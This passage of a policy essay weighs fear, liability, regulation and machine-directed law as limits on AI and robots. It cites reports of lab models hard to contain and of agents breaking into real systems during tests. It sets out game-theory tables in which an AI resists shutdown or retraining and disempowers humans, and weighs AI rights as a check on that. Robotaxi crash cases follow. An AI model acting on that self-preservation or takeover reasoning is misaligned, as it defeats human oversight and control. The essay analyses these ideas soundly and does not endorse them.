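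The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much difference this makes. Its model of AI progress puts the delay in dangerous capabilities at a median of 2 to 3 days, which Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks is slightly too low. Taking the middle of that range, each day of postponed pretraining delays the danger by only

2.5 / 42 ≈ 0.06 days,

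or about an hour and a half. Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, so much of the progress that would have gone into the model still happens.

Amodei also promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new leading model to improve future ones. This could matter more because the wait recurs with every model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's forecasting model and finds that 14-day waits would delay superintelligence by 37 days, and 60-day waits by 126. The delays are small because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the policy to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

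Many of the companies' staff are more worried than these measures suggest. On 24 November Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had struggled to contain or control them in tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

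Keeping a model internal would protect the public from misuse, but it is a weak defence against loss of control. Anthropic's four incidents happened during tests, and both monitoring cases happened during OpenAI's internal coding work. Anthropic similarly said in its reply to Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

### Three premises

The argument that fear actually constrains the most capable AI models has three premises: the people who decide are afraid, they act on their fear to their own disadvantage, and their rivals do not go ahead in their place.

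There is good evidence that many of them are afraid. Amodei names loss of control as a serious risk. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and has called for a pause. But they fear other things too. Anthropic said it delayed mainly to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up the model. Protecting the weights is largely a defence against theft.

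OpenAI also had mixed motives. Its September pause became public hours after it disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites, and Florida was already suing it over ChatGPT. Earlier that month, Siddiqui (2026) noted in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that the company was also short of computing power. A company in that position might slow down partly to avoid lawsuits, regulation or embarrassment.

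People disagree about how much an AI company loses by holding back. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic leads a rival by three months, a six-week pause uses up almost half of its lead. A commenter adds that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to safety work, which probably sets it back more than the pause does.

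Investors didn't seem to mind the delay, as Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*. They may have thought it would cost Anthropic little money, or valued a company that looked careful, but one morning's trading is weak evidence either way. If Lifland's estimate is right, Anthropic gave up little progress. That small sacrifice shows some fear, but less than one would expect from people who thought catastrophe was likely within a year.

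The third premise is the weakest. A summary from Fudan University of a report on a possible pause makes the usual objection that a laboratory which stops alone falls behind without achieving its wider safety aims. Let d be the length of a company's pause and L its lead over the next company. If the others carry on at the same speed, the date when somebody first builds a dangerous model moves back by at most

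min(d, L).

A company with a two-month lead could gain six weeks by pausing for six weeks, but only two months by pausing for a year. If all the American companies paused together, the most they could gain would be their lead over Chinese companies, which Amodei puts at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Only an agreement that included China would remove this limit.

Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, and would pause AI research as soon as possible to negotiate an international deal. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks careful training and a willingness to hold models back can greatly reduce the risk. He rejects a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland's position seems stronger if alignment will take that long, but it depends on China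 accepting a deal that the American president shows little interest in offering.

The third premise matters less for smaller harms. If OpenAI keeps its models off the internet during training, they can't break into a stranger's computers in that time, whatever Google or a Chinese company does. Fear, helped by the threat of lawsuits, probably limits these smaller harms. It has made some developers test their models more carefully and contain them better, though it has hardly delayed more dangerous models.

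### The complaint that revolt is a distraction

Critics have long objected that talk of rebellion draws attention away from ordinary harm. For example, readers who see the headline about a robot's "attack" on a boy in Urumqi may wonder what the robot wanted, when it would be more useful to ask why nobody had put up a rope to keep people back.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this objection in survey experiments, published in 2025, with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. People who read about AI as a threat to human existence became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. So fear of a distant danger doesn't seem to reduce the public's other worries. Legislatures' time and companies' safety budgets are more limited, and the experiments can't show whether this fear diverts them from immediate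 harms.

The usual reply is that ordinary law can't undo a loss of control. Product law depends on somebody being able to stop the product. If a robot keeps hitting people, its maker can recall it and courts can award damages to the injured. But nobody can recall a machine that has copied itself onto strangers' computers and resists being switched off, and the damages might be too large for any company to pay. This is a good reason to prevent such an event rather than rely on compensation afterwards. It isn't evidence of how likely the event is, and people who agree about the stakes can still disagree about how much to spend on prevention.

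For agents, the two sides often want the same precautions. Anthropic believes that its four incidents, which involved reckless models, would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. That isolation would also hinder a rebelling model. Monitors that an agent can't switch off would help in both cases too. The precautions overlap less for robots. Better alignment research would not have protected the boy in Urumqi, and a rope two metres from the robot would do little to stop a machine that intended to cross it.

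## Laws addressed to the machine itself

Liability law and product regulation apply to the people who build, sell and use machines, but some scholars want the law to restrain the machine directly, as it restrains people. A court could make the machine pay damages from its own assets. Lawmakers could give it rights it would not want to lose. Developers could also train it to obey the law even when nobody would punish it.

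| Proposal | What the machine has | What is supposed to make it obey |
|---|---|---|
| Machine as defendant | Assets that a court can seize | The loss of those assets |
| Machine as holder of rights | Property, contracts and access to courts | The loss of future income |
| Machine trained to obey the law | Duties only | Its training |

### Robots as defendants

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider eventually giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots the legal status of "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused. The Commission did not take up the idea, and in 2020 the Parliament itself said that AI systems should not have legal personality.

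Companies are legal persons though nobody thinks they are conscious, so the proposal is not as strange as it sounds. Sandberg (2016), commenting on an early draft of it in *Law-abiding robots?*, explains that the law separates subjects, which have rights and duties and can be sued, from objects, which cannot be sued. If a cleaning robot breaks a neighbour's window to get at cleaning supplies, the robot is an object, so the neighbour has to work out which person or company to sue.

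The draft recommended strict liability, backed by compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. It would also have reduced people's share of the responsibility as the robot became more autonomous. Sandberg pointed out that if a robot learns by itself that breaking a neighbour's windows is useful, its owner and maker may escape all responsibility. Electronic personhood would let the neighbour sue the robot instead. But the robot could pay damages only with money somebody had given it, so for the neighbour this would amount to insurance.

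The main objection is that personhood would protect the people behind the machine. Ning and Ding cite Bryson, Diamantis and Grant, who argue that it could allow "responsibility laundering". Suppose a company runs 1,000 delivery robots, each a separate legal person with $20,000 of its own, and one of them causes a $500,000 injury. If the victim can sue only that robot, she recovers 4% of her loss, although the fleet holds $20 million. A New York taxi owner did something similar in the 1960s by dividing his cabs among ten companies, two to each. Lawmakers could prevent this by keeping the owner and maker liable as well, but then the robot's personhood would add almost nothing.

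Several American states have moved to rule out legal personhood for AI. Idaho and Utah have already done so by declaration, Ning and Ding report. An Ohio bill would also stop AI systems from owning property, marrying, running a company or bearing liability, and would hold their users liable, according to the Ohio Legislative Service Commission's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025). The bill was still in committee in April 2026, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page. A similar Missouri bill, summarised in the Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1769*, would declare all AI systems non-sentient.

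Sentience is irrelevant to legal personhood, since companies own property without it. Denying machines personhood prevents the trick with the delivery robots, but it doesn't settle the harder problem of which human should pay.

### What a penalty means to a robot

In *Remedies for Robots* (2019), Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey asked what a court could usefully do to a robot. Damages compensate the victim no matter who pays them, but they deter only a wrongdoer that takes them into account, and a robot feels no shame or fear.

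A designer could program a robot to count expected fines as a cost, but the robot would then break the law whenever the benefit exceeded the expected fine. If illegal parking carries a $100 fine and the police catch one offender in 20, a delivery robot would park illegally whenever doing so saved more than $5, whereas many people park legally even when nobody is watching.

Switching off a robot that has caused harm would mostly punish its owner, and other robots running the same software would be unaffected. A court order to change the software is more useful because it can apply to every copy and prevent the next accident. Lemley and Casey point out that somebody has to translate such an order "into code the robot can understand" (quoted in *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025). Language models make this easier because they can read a court order in plain English,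 though a model that understands an order may still not follow it.

A penalty can deter a machine directly only if the machine has aims that the penalty would set back. Most of today's robots don't, but more capable machines might.

### Shared law or shared values

In 2009 the economist Robin Hanson asked his students what kind of future robots they wanted. Most wanted robots that were small, dim and easy to kill, with a lower status than people and no values of their own. When Tesla announced its robot, it similarly promised that people could overpower it. Experts Hanson met at a workshop would accept very capable robots, but thought it essential that they have the right values.

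Hanson disagreed with both groups. He argued that someone who has to emigrate looks for a country where they can earn a living and nobody will rob them. They don't look for one full of weak and stupid people, or choose by how the inhabitants answer a survey about values. Similarly, people should want robots that are productive and law-abiding, and needn't care much what the robots do with their earnings. Once robots are far more capable than humans, people will be like retirees living on their savings, and will mainly need the robots to respect their property. Hanson thought robots were more likely to do so if they used the same law to keep the peace among themselves.

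### Why both sides would attack

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) use game theory to make a related argument about AI systems that are about as capable as people, can plan, and have goals that partly conflict with ours. Such a system is currently property, so its owner may switch it off or retrain it, and will want to if a replacement would serve the owner better. A system that foresees this has a reason to resist, and if it does, the police and the government will side with the owner.

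For humans, "attacking" means shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it. For the AI, it means permanently depriving humans of power, because a limited attack would invite retaliation. Each cell lists the AI's payoff first.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000; 1,000 | 5,000; 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | 0; 5,000 | 3,000; 3,000 |

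Humans and the AI face a prisoner's dilemma. If humans attack, the AI gets a payoff of 1,000 by attacking and 0 by not attacking. If humans leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by not attacking. Attacking is better for the AI either way, and the same is true for humans, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each when they could have had 3,000 each. Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects humans to switch it off.

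A right not to be deleted is a fragile solution. In the model, humans can respect this right and still make the AI work for them, in which case the AI gets 1,500 and humans get 3,500. The AI then prefers obeying to attacking. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give up more than 1,000 to keep the AI peaceful. They would then have less than the 3,000 they get by leaving it alone, and the arrangement would collapse. The AI also has reason to doubt a promise that humans lose so much by keeping.

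### How trade changes the payoffs

Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who damage them. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time. Without enforceable contracts, a buyer who takes the vaccine and doesn't provide the computing time gets a payoff of 5, while an honest buyer gets 3, so nobody trades. If the seller can sue, cheating brings 2, and both sides do better by keeping the bargain and getting 3 each. The AI needs property rights to keep what it earns. It needs the right to sue for damage because otherwise people could extort good terms from it by threatening to destroy it.

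A payoff of 3 is tiny compared with 5,000, but trade can continue and an attack ends it. After 1,667 trades each side has 5,001, and the game becomes:

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000; 1,000 | 5,000; 0 |
| **AI trades** | 0; 5,000 | over 5,000; over 5,000 |

Peace is now stable if each side expects it. War is stable too, because a side that expects an attack still gets 1,000 by attacking and 0 by trading. How confident must the AI be? Let T be the total value of trade to each side, and p the chance that humans will trade. If each side has to choose once, at the start, trading is better for the AI when

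pT > 5,000p + 1,000(1 − p), or p > 1,000 / (T − 4,000).

| Number of trades | T | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 5,000 | 15,000 | 9% |

So 1,667 trades are barely enough, and peace becomes robust only when both sides expect far more. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting the rights early, while humans could still dominate the AI, because humans would be giving something up, which would be a convincing sign that they mean to trade.

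### What the bargain depends on

The AI has to value what it will own in the future. If it discounts later gains, so that each trade is worth a fraction r less than the one before, endless trade is worth 3/r, which exceeds 5,000 only if r is below 0.06%. At 0.1% it is worth 3,000, so no number of trades would reach 5,000. An AI that expects its owner to replace it within months might discount the future much more steeply than that. Salib and Goldstein, who leave out discounting, are therefore too optimistic in saying that including it would generally just require more trades.

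Their model also gives an attacker a total of 5,000 no matter when it attacks, so an AI that attacks late loses everything it has earned from trade. If it could keep those earnings, past trade would give it no reason to stay peaceful, and future trade would have to be worth more than 5,000 at every stage to prevent an attack.

The AI must also expect people to obey the courts. No court can enforce a promise not to attack, since the winner would control the courts, so Salib and Goldstein rely on courts only for ordinary deals. Some object that law merely reflects power, and they reply that judges, police and companies use law to coordinate. They also observe that foreign companies usually have secure contracts without a vote, because a country that robbed them would lose their business. This is reasonable, but a foreign company can take its business elsewhere, and an AI on its owner's servers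 may not be able to. Bills like Ohio's would give an AI even less reason for confidence in its contracts.

Finally, humans must still have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that this could remain true even if AI became better at every task, because of comparative advantage. In their example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her taxes in half an hour, but she hires a slower accountant for $300 because her half-hour is worth $500. An AI short of computer chips might likewise pay people to maintain its servers. But if it is short of energy, people compete with it for that energy, and Salib and Goldstein accept that it would then do better to let them starve. Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee a wage that people can live on.

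### A much stronger party

The most serious objection is that a far stronger AI need not keep to the bargain. Suppose an AI would win a war with probability w, and the war would destroy a fraction d of everything. War is then worth w(1 − d) of the total to the AI. In Salib and Goldstein's example, w is 50% and d is 20%, so each side expects 40% from fighting and prefers a peaceful split that gives it more.

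With w = 99% and d = 2%, the AI can expect 97% from war. A peaceful split is still possible, but it leaves humans with at most 3%. Humans who own much more than that have to hand most of it over or rely on future trade being valuable enough to make up the difference.

Salib and Goldstein accept that the rights would not restrain an AI that could defeat people with little loss to itself and needs nothing from them. They think an AI would have to be extremely powerful to reach that point. But the rights could help it get there, since it could spend its earnings on computing power, weapons or political influence. They would therefore attach duties to the rights, such as a duty not to improve itself without human oversight, with penalties based on how much power the AI gains from a violation. They also oppose giving AI systems a right to privacy or a right to copy themselves freely.

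They conclude that the rights are still more likely to reduce the danger than to increase it, because without them conflict is nearly certain. That follows from the first payoff table, in which a capable AI with conflicting goals is assumed to exist already. If developers can avoid building one, or keep it under control, rights that help it accumulate wealth look much less attractive.

### When the law would still protect the weak

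Hanson answered the same objection from his readers in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*. He argued that working people could rob or kill all the retirees today but don't, because it would be hard to organise, the victims have friends everywhere, and everyone would wonder which group was next. Hanson admits that violence is more common between groups that live apart, so he advises against keeping robots separate or treating them as slaves.

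The researcher Katja Grace at first doubted that law could protect people from much more capable machines, but then partly changed her mind. She describes law as a commitment by a very large group to side with whoever is being dominated. Anyone who wants to break the commitment has to recruit a majority secretly, and everyone they approach has a reason to report them. On this view, whether law protects humans depends mainly on whether there are many powerful parties, none stronger than the rest combined, and little on how weak humans are.

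To see how the fear of being next works, suppose humans own a share s of all wealth, and the machines consider seizing it and dividing it in proportion to what they already have. A machine's wealth would grow by a factor of 1/(1 − s). If there is a chance p that it will be the next victim and lose everything, the seizure pays only if

(1 − p) / (1 − s) > 1, or p < s.

When humans own 10% of the wealth, a machine should refuse to join in taking it if it sees more than a 10% chance of being the next target. The temptation to take the humans' share shrinks as the share does.

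This protection fails if p is close to zero. Grace worries most about an obvious line between humans and machines, which would let the machines treat the seizure as a one-off. She would prefer a wide mix of robots and robot-human combinations, all under the same laws. She also admits that people may refrain from robbing the weak partly out of compassion, which machines might lack.

*The case for AI property rights* relies on the same fear, so its argument, unlike Salib and Goldstein's, does not depend on human labour staying valuable. The other 49 American states could amend the constitution and seize Alaska's wealth of roughly $1 trillion, but nobody would feel that their property was safe afterwards. The essay names cases in which this logic fails: a single AI that surpasses everyone else, AI systems that coordinate so well that they act as one, and a rule that only AI systems may own property.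 Copies of one model might well act as one, so a world with millions of AI agents could contain only a few independent parties.

### Machines trained to obey the law

A machine trained to obey the law would not need property or fear to make it comply. O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI agents should serve their owners loyally but refuse to break the law for them. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it is too risky, much like the delivery robot with its $5 calculation. Law-following agents would have legal duties but no rights, so they would not be legal persons.

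*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) traces the idea to the law on human agents, who must obey the law whatever their employer wants, so that the employer can't profit by having someone else do the harm. O'Keefe and colleagues think the case is strongest in government, because officials often have immunity from lawsuits and an AI workforce might carry out illegal orders that human staff would refuse. They would require proof that an AI agent follows the law before a government uses it.

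That proof would be hard to provide. Sandberg warned that designers who want to verify that a robot is law-abiding may have to give up deep neural networks, which today's agents are built from. Developers could train a model to obey the law, as they train models to follow the behaviour specifications that AI companies publish, but they couldn't guarantee that it would. If they could, they could probably give the model other good values too. The advantage of law is that legislatures have already written and debated it, while a company writes its specification itself.

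The agent also has to know which laws to follow. In a discussion under his earlier post, *Law-Following AI 1*, O'Keefe explains that he means only a defined set of laws. A critic replies that an AI that follows human preferences would obey any obviously good law anyway. This misses the cases O'Keefe cares about most, in which the agent's owner prefers something illegal. In the later article, he and his colleagues suggest starting with basic tort law and the central parts of criminal and constitutional law.

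Even basic law is often vague. A driver must take "reasonable" care, and courts decide afterwards what was reasonable. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open how much legal risk an agent may take. One possible rule would let an agent act whenever it is at least 95% sure that the action is legal. A person who took two such risks a week might break the law five times a year, but a fleet of agents that took 10,000 a day could break it up to 500 times a day. A much stricter threshold would make the agents refuse a lot of ordinary work.

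Laws can also conflict, as when an American court orders a company to hand over data that European privacy law protects. A human lawyer would probably try to negotiate a narrower order. An agent could stop and ask a lawyer, which seems best as long as such cases are rare.

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that many laws depend on intent, which is hard to apply to a machine, and that an act that is harmless when one person does it can do damage when AI systems repeat it at great speed or scale. Large numbers of trading agents, for example, might learn to get around market manipulation rules that lawmakers wrote for human traders. In August 2025 more than forty scholars met to work on the open questions, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026).

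These difficulties matter less for clear crimes such as breaking into a hospital's computers. But an agent can be wrong about the facts, as Anthropic's models seem to have been when they broke into real companies' systems during tests. A model that believes it is attacking a practice target with permission doesn't think it is breaking the law, so training it to obey the law is not enough to stop it.

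## Driverless cars as a test of all four constraints

Driverless cars offer the best evidence of how liability, regulation, design and fear work in practice. They have done a human job among the public for years. People sue their makers, states license them, engineers limit where and how they drive, and many people fear them. Researchers can also compare their crashes with those of human drivers, which nobody can yet do for home robots.

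*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, a research institute funded by American car insurers, explains the scale engineers use for automated driving. A Level 2 car, such as a Tesla on Autopilot, steers and brakes while a person watches and stays ready to take over. A Level 4 car, such as a Waymo robotaxi, does all the driving under certain conditions and needs no supervision.

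### The safety driver in Tempe

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to watch the road and brake if necessary, had been streaming a television show on her phone.

The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was then more than 100 metres away, travelling at about 43 miles per hour, and a car can stop from that speed in about 30 metres. But the software kept changing its classification of her, and Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving, and had cut the staff in each test car from two to one.

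Uber stopped its tests almost at once, before any authority acted. Arizona's governor suspended them eight days after the crash, and Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family a few days later. When it resumed testing in Pittsburgh that December, it put two people in each car and left the Volvo's braking on. It agreed to sell the whole programme in 2020.

Criminal law was far slower and punished only one person. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging the company. Another prosecutor charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

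The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had already described this pattern in the paper *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator, who had little control over a largely automated system, takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and its maker. Elish's examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of Air France flight 447.

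Vasquez fits the description imperfectly, because watching the road was her whole job and she wasn't doing it. But people are bad at supervising machines. IIHS notes that the monotony wears down their attention and that many drivers trust the automation too much. Uber still chose to rely on one person at a time. Vasquez and Uber both seem to have been at fault, and convicting only Vasquez gave the people who could change the software little reason to do so.

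### Cruise and the missing seconds

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then pulled over, dragging her about six metres. Investigators hired by Cruise found that the software had mistaken the impact for a collision with the side of the car. Pulling over is sensible after a minor collision, but here it added to her injuries.

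California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later. Its main reasons were that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. According to the DMV, the company's first presentation of the crash had left out the dragging. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide, recalled its software and lost its chief executive. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the cost and growing competition.

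The permit order came first and had the largest effect. No verdict could have come in time to stop the service that autumn, and Cruise had already withdrawn its cars when it filed the recall. But the order might have been milder if Cruise had been candid, so the case doesn't show that one bad crash is enough to close a company.

The public couldn't easily tell how dangerous Cruise's cars were. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, the study behind the insurance institute's summary, counted 41 driverless Cruise crashes serious enough that a person would probably, or at least possibly, have reported them to the police. They could not calculate a rate because Cruise did not publish adequate mileage. If the company's round figure of 5 million driverless miles is right, the rate was

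41 / 5 ≈ 8 per million miles,

about twice the human rate in the same study. This is a rough estimate, and other drivers caused most of those crashes, but it gives no reason to think that the DMV stopped an unusually safe service.

### Tesla and the dropped phone

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Florida when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car ran a stop sign and a red light at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

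In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible. It awarded about $43 million in compensation from Tesla and $200 million in punitive damages, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese news report. Tesla appealed. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict, or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation. They argued that excessive awards hold back useful innovation. The smaller request would reduce the total to

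$43 million + 3 × $43 million = $172 million.

The award is a weaker deterrent than its size suggests. If Tesla's third of the loss is $43 million, the jury put the whole loss at about $130 million, and Tesla would pay nearly twice that. But if Tesla paid nothing in more than about half of similar cases, it would pay for less than the full harm on average. Tesla won two Autopilot trials in California in 2023, and in October 2026 a federal appeals court undid a class action over the company's self-driving claims, according to Law360's *Transpo Tracker*. However, Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) reports another settlement that September.

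Federal regulators began investigating Autopilot in August 2021. In December 2023, before the jury ruled, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars in the United States and sent them software with more warnings for inattentive drivers. Crashes continued, and within months regulators opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. The recall left the design largely unchanged, with drivers still supervising a system that rarely required them to intervene.

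### Waymo and the construction zones

Waymo, a sister company of Google, began offering public rides on freeways in November 2025. The next spring, its cars repeatedly drove into closed construction lanes. EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026) describes six incidents in Phoenix in April and a day in May when seven cars entered construction lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The software could miss a work zone or focus on another hazard, and the car would continue at freeway speed.

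This time Waymo acted first, restricting freeway driving in May and then filing a recall of 3,871 vehicles in June, as eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* reports. The company returned to the freeways later in the year with new software.

The fix wasn't good enough. On 5 November 2026 three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, finding an "imminent hazard to public safety", as quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

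The DMV could act in six days because it didn't have to prove a defect in court. According to a letter from the state's utilities regulator (CPUC, 2026), the DMV grants a permit only if it is satisfied that the cars pose no unreasonable risk, and a company needs approval before it expands the area where they operate. When the DMV lost confidence in part of the service, it changed the permit. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo must now show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes before they return.

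Waymo then went further than the DMV required and paused freeway rides in all five areas that had them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California has no authority (Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It continued rides on ordinary streets and freeway tests with a trained person in the car.

Waymo's pause makes it hard to tell whether the Californian order is what keeps its cars off the freeways. If the DMV withdrew the order tomorrow and Waymo's policy stayed the same, the cars would probably stay off for now, so the order may currently make no difference. But Waymo may have paused elsewhere partly because of the order. It had also wrongly trusted its own repair once already. The order will matter most when Waymo thinks its cars are ready and the DMV disagrees.

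The car that tried to pass the police looked disobedient, but it is much more likely that it failed to understand the roadblock than that it had an aim of its own. Since 2026, California has had more ways to deal with such behaviour. Emergency officials can order driverless cars out of an area, and the DMV can restrict or suspend the permit of a company whose cars don't comply, according to Sierra Daily News. ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* (2026) reports that police can also cite a driverless car for a traffic violation.

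### How safe Waymo's cars are

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo calculates that they were in 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same places. The count includes every injury crash in which a Waymo car in traffic hit something or was hit, whoever was at fault. Waymo had about 182 of these crashes, while human drivers would have had about 1,023 at their rate of 3.77 per million miles.

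The hardest part of comparing driverless cars with human drivers is that companies have to report even minor injuries, while people often don't call the police. Waymo therefore raises the human figure, assuming from a national study that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Teoh and colleagues instead read reports of 736 crashes involving driverless and supervised cars, and kept only those that a reasonable person might have reported if the car had no expensive sensors or company name on it.

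| | Waymo's analysis | Insurance institute's analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Through June 2026 | 2021 to 2024 |
| Waymo's driverless miles | 271.3 million | About 50 million |
| Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Human injury crashes per million miles | 3.77 | 1.49 |
| Difference | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |

The agreement is reassuring because the methods are so different. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human rate in Waymo's analysis would be 3.77 × 0.68 ≈ 2.56, and its cars' rate would still be 74% lower. For crashes of all severities, Teoh and colleagues found 68% fewer, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. Results by city ranged from 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix to slightly more in Austin, where the sample was small.

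The second study is only partly independent, since Waymo supplied its own mileage and crash reports. Also, nearly half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues kept had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to injure. This probably explains only a little of the difference, because Waymo also had 82% fewer crashes that set off an airbag, and its airbags work even when the car is empty.

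Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to draw conclusions about deaths. A fleet with the same fatal crash rate as human drivers in the institute's data would be in about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. That fleet would still be in three or fewer about 15% of the time, so a low count could easily be luck.

Neither analysis covers freeways, so the DMV's order, which concerns freeways, doesn't contradict Waymo's safety record. Driving into a construction zone without hitting anyone also doesn't count as a crash, although the next car to do it might kill a worker.

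### Six days or six years

| Response | Starting point | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona suspends Uber's tests | Fatal crash | 8 days | No more tests in the state |
| California suspends Cruise's permits | Crash | 22 days | End of driverless service |
| California restricts Waymo | Construction incident of 5 November | 6 days | No driverless freeway trips |
| Waymo files a recall | Bay Area incidents of 18 May | 30 days | New software |
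| Tesla files a recall | Start of federal investigation | 28 months | More warnings |
| Jury rules against Tesla | Fatal crash | 6 years and 3 months | $243 million, under appeal |

Recalls can be quick when the company agrees there is a problem, and slow when it doesn't. Suppose a fleet drives 5 million miles a week with a fault that injures one person every 10 million miles. On average, the fault would injure about 0.4 people in the six days before a permit order, 2 in the 30 days before a recall, and about 160 in the roughly six years before a verdict like the one against Tesla. Nobody would leave the fault alone for six years, because other pressures act sooner.

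A fast order can also be wrong. On ordinary streets, Waymo's cars have 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers. If a regulator mistakenly took a fleet that drives 5 million miles a week off those streets for a week, and people drove those miles instead, there would be about 15 more injury crashes. Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety offices, warned against overreacting to "a single viral video", according to Smart Cities Dive. The DMV mostly avoided this mistake by restricting only freeways, where the problem was.

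Public fear has not stopped Waymo from growing. Surveys by the motoring association AAA have found that most American drivers are afraid to ride in a driverless car, yet Waymo's driverless mileage grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and June 2026. Teoh and colleagues write that the Uber and Cruise crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down both programmes. That is plausible for Cruise, but Uber continued its programme for more than two years after its crash. In both cases people feared being run over, which has little to do with machines rebelling.

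### What the sequence can't show

The dates show which constraint responded first, but liability is supposed to work before anybody is hurt. If Waymo's engineers made their cars cautious because they expected to pay for every crash, then liability prevented hundreds of crashes that no timeline would include. These four episodes are also a biased sample, because each began after prevention had failed.

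Expected verdicts may have mattered. A robotaxi company has no driver to share the blame with, and Waymo belongs to one of the richest companies in the world, so it can expect to pay for most of the harm its cars cause. Tesla can blame the driver, as it did in the Benavides case, where the jury put two-thirds of the fault on the driver, McGee. Waymo did not carry public passengers on freeways until 2025, while Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads with stop signs and traffic lights.

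But Waymo also needed a California permit to carry passengers without a driver, while Tesla needed none to sell a Level 2 system. Liability and regulation both put more pressure on Waymo, so comparing it with Tesla can't separate their effects. General Motors is a better comparison. In 2017 it introduced Super Cruise, another Level 2 system, which tracked the driver's eyes and worked only on mapped highways. General Motors and Tesla faced the same courts and could both blame the driver, so the threat of lawsuits doesn't by itself explain why their systems differed.

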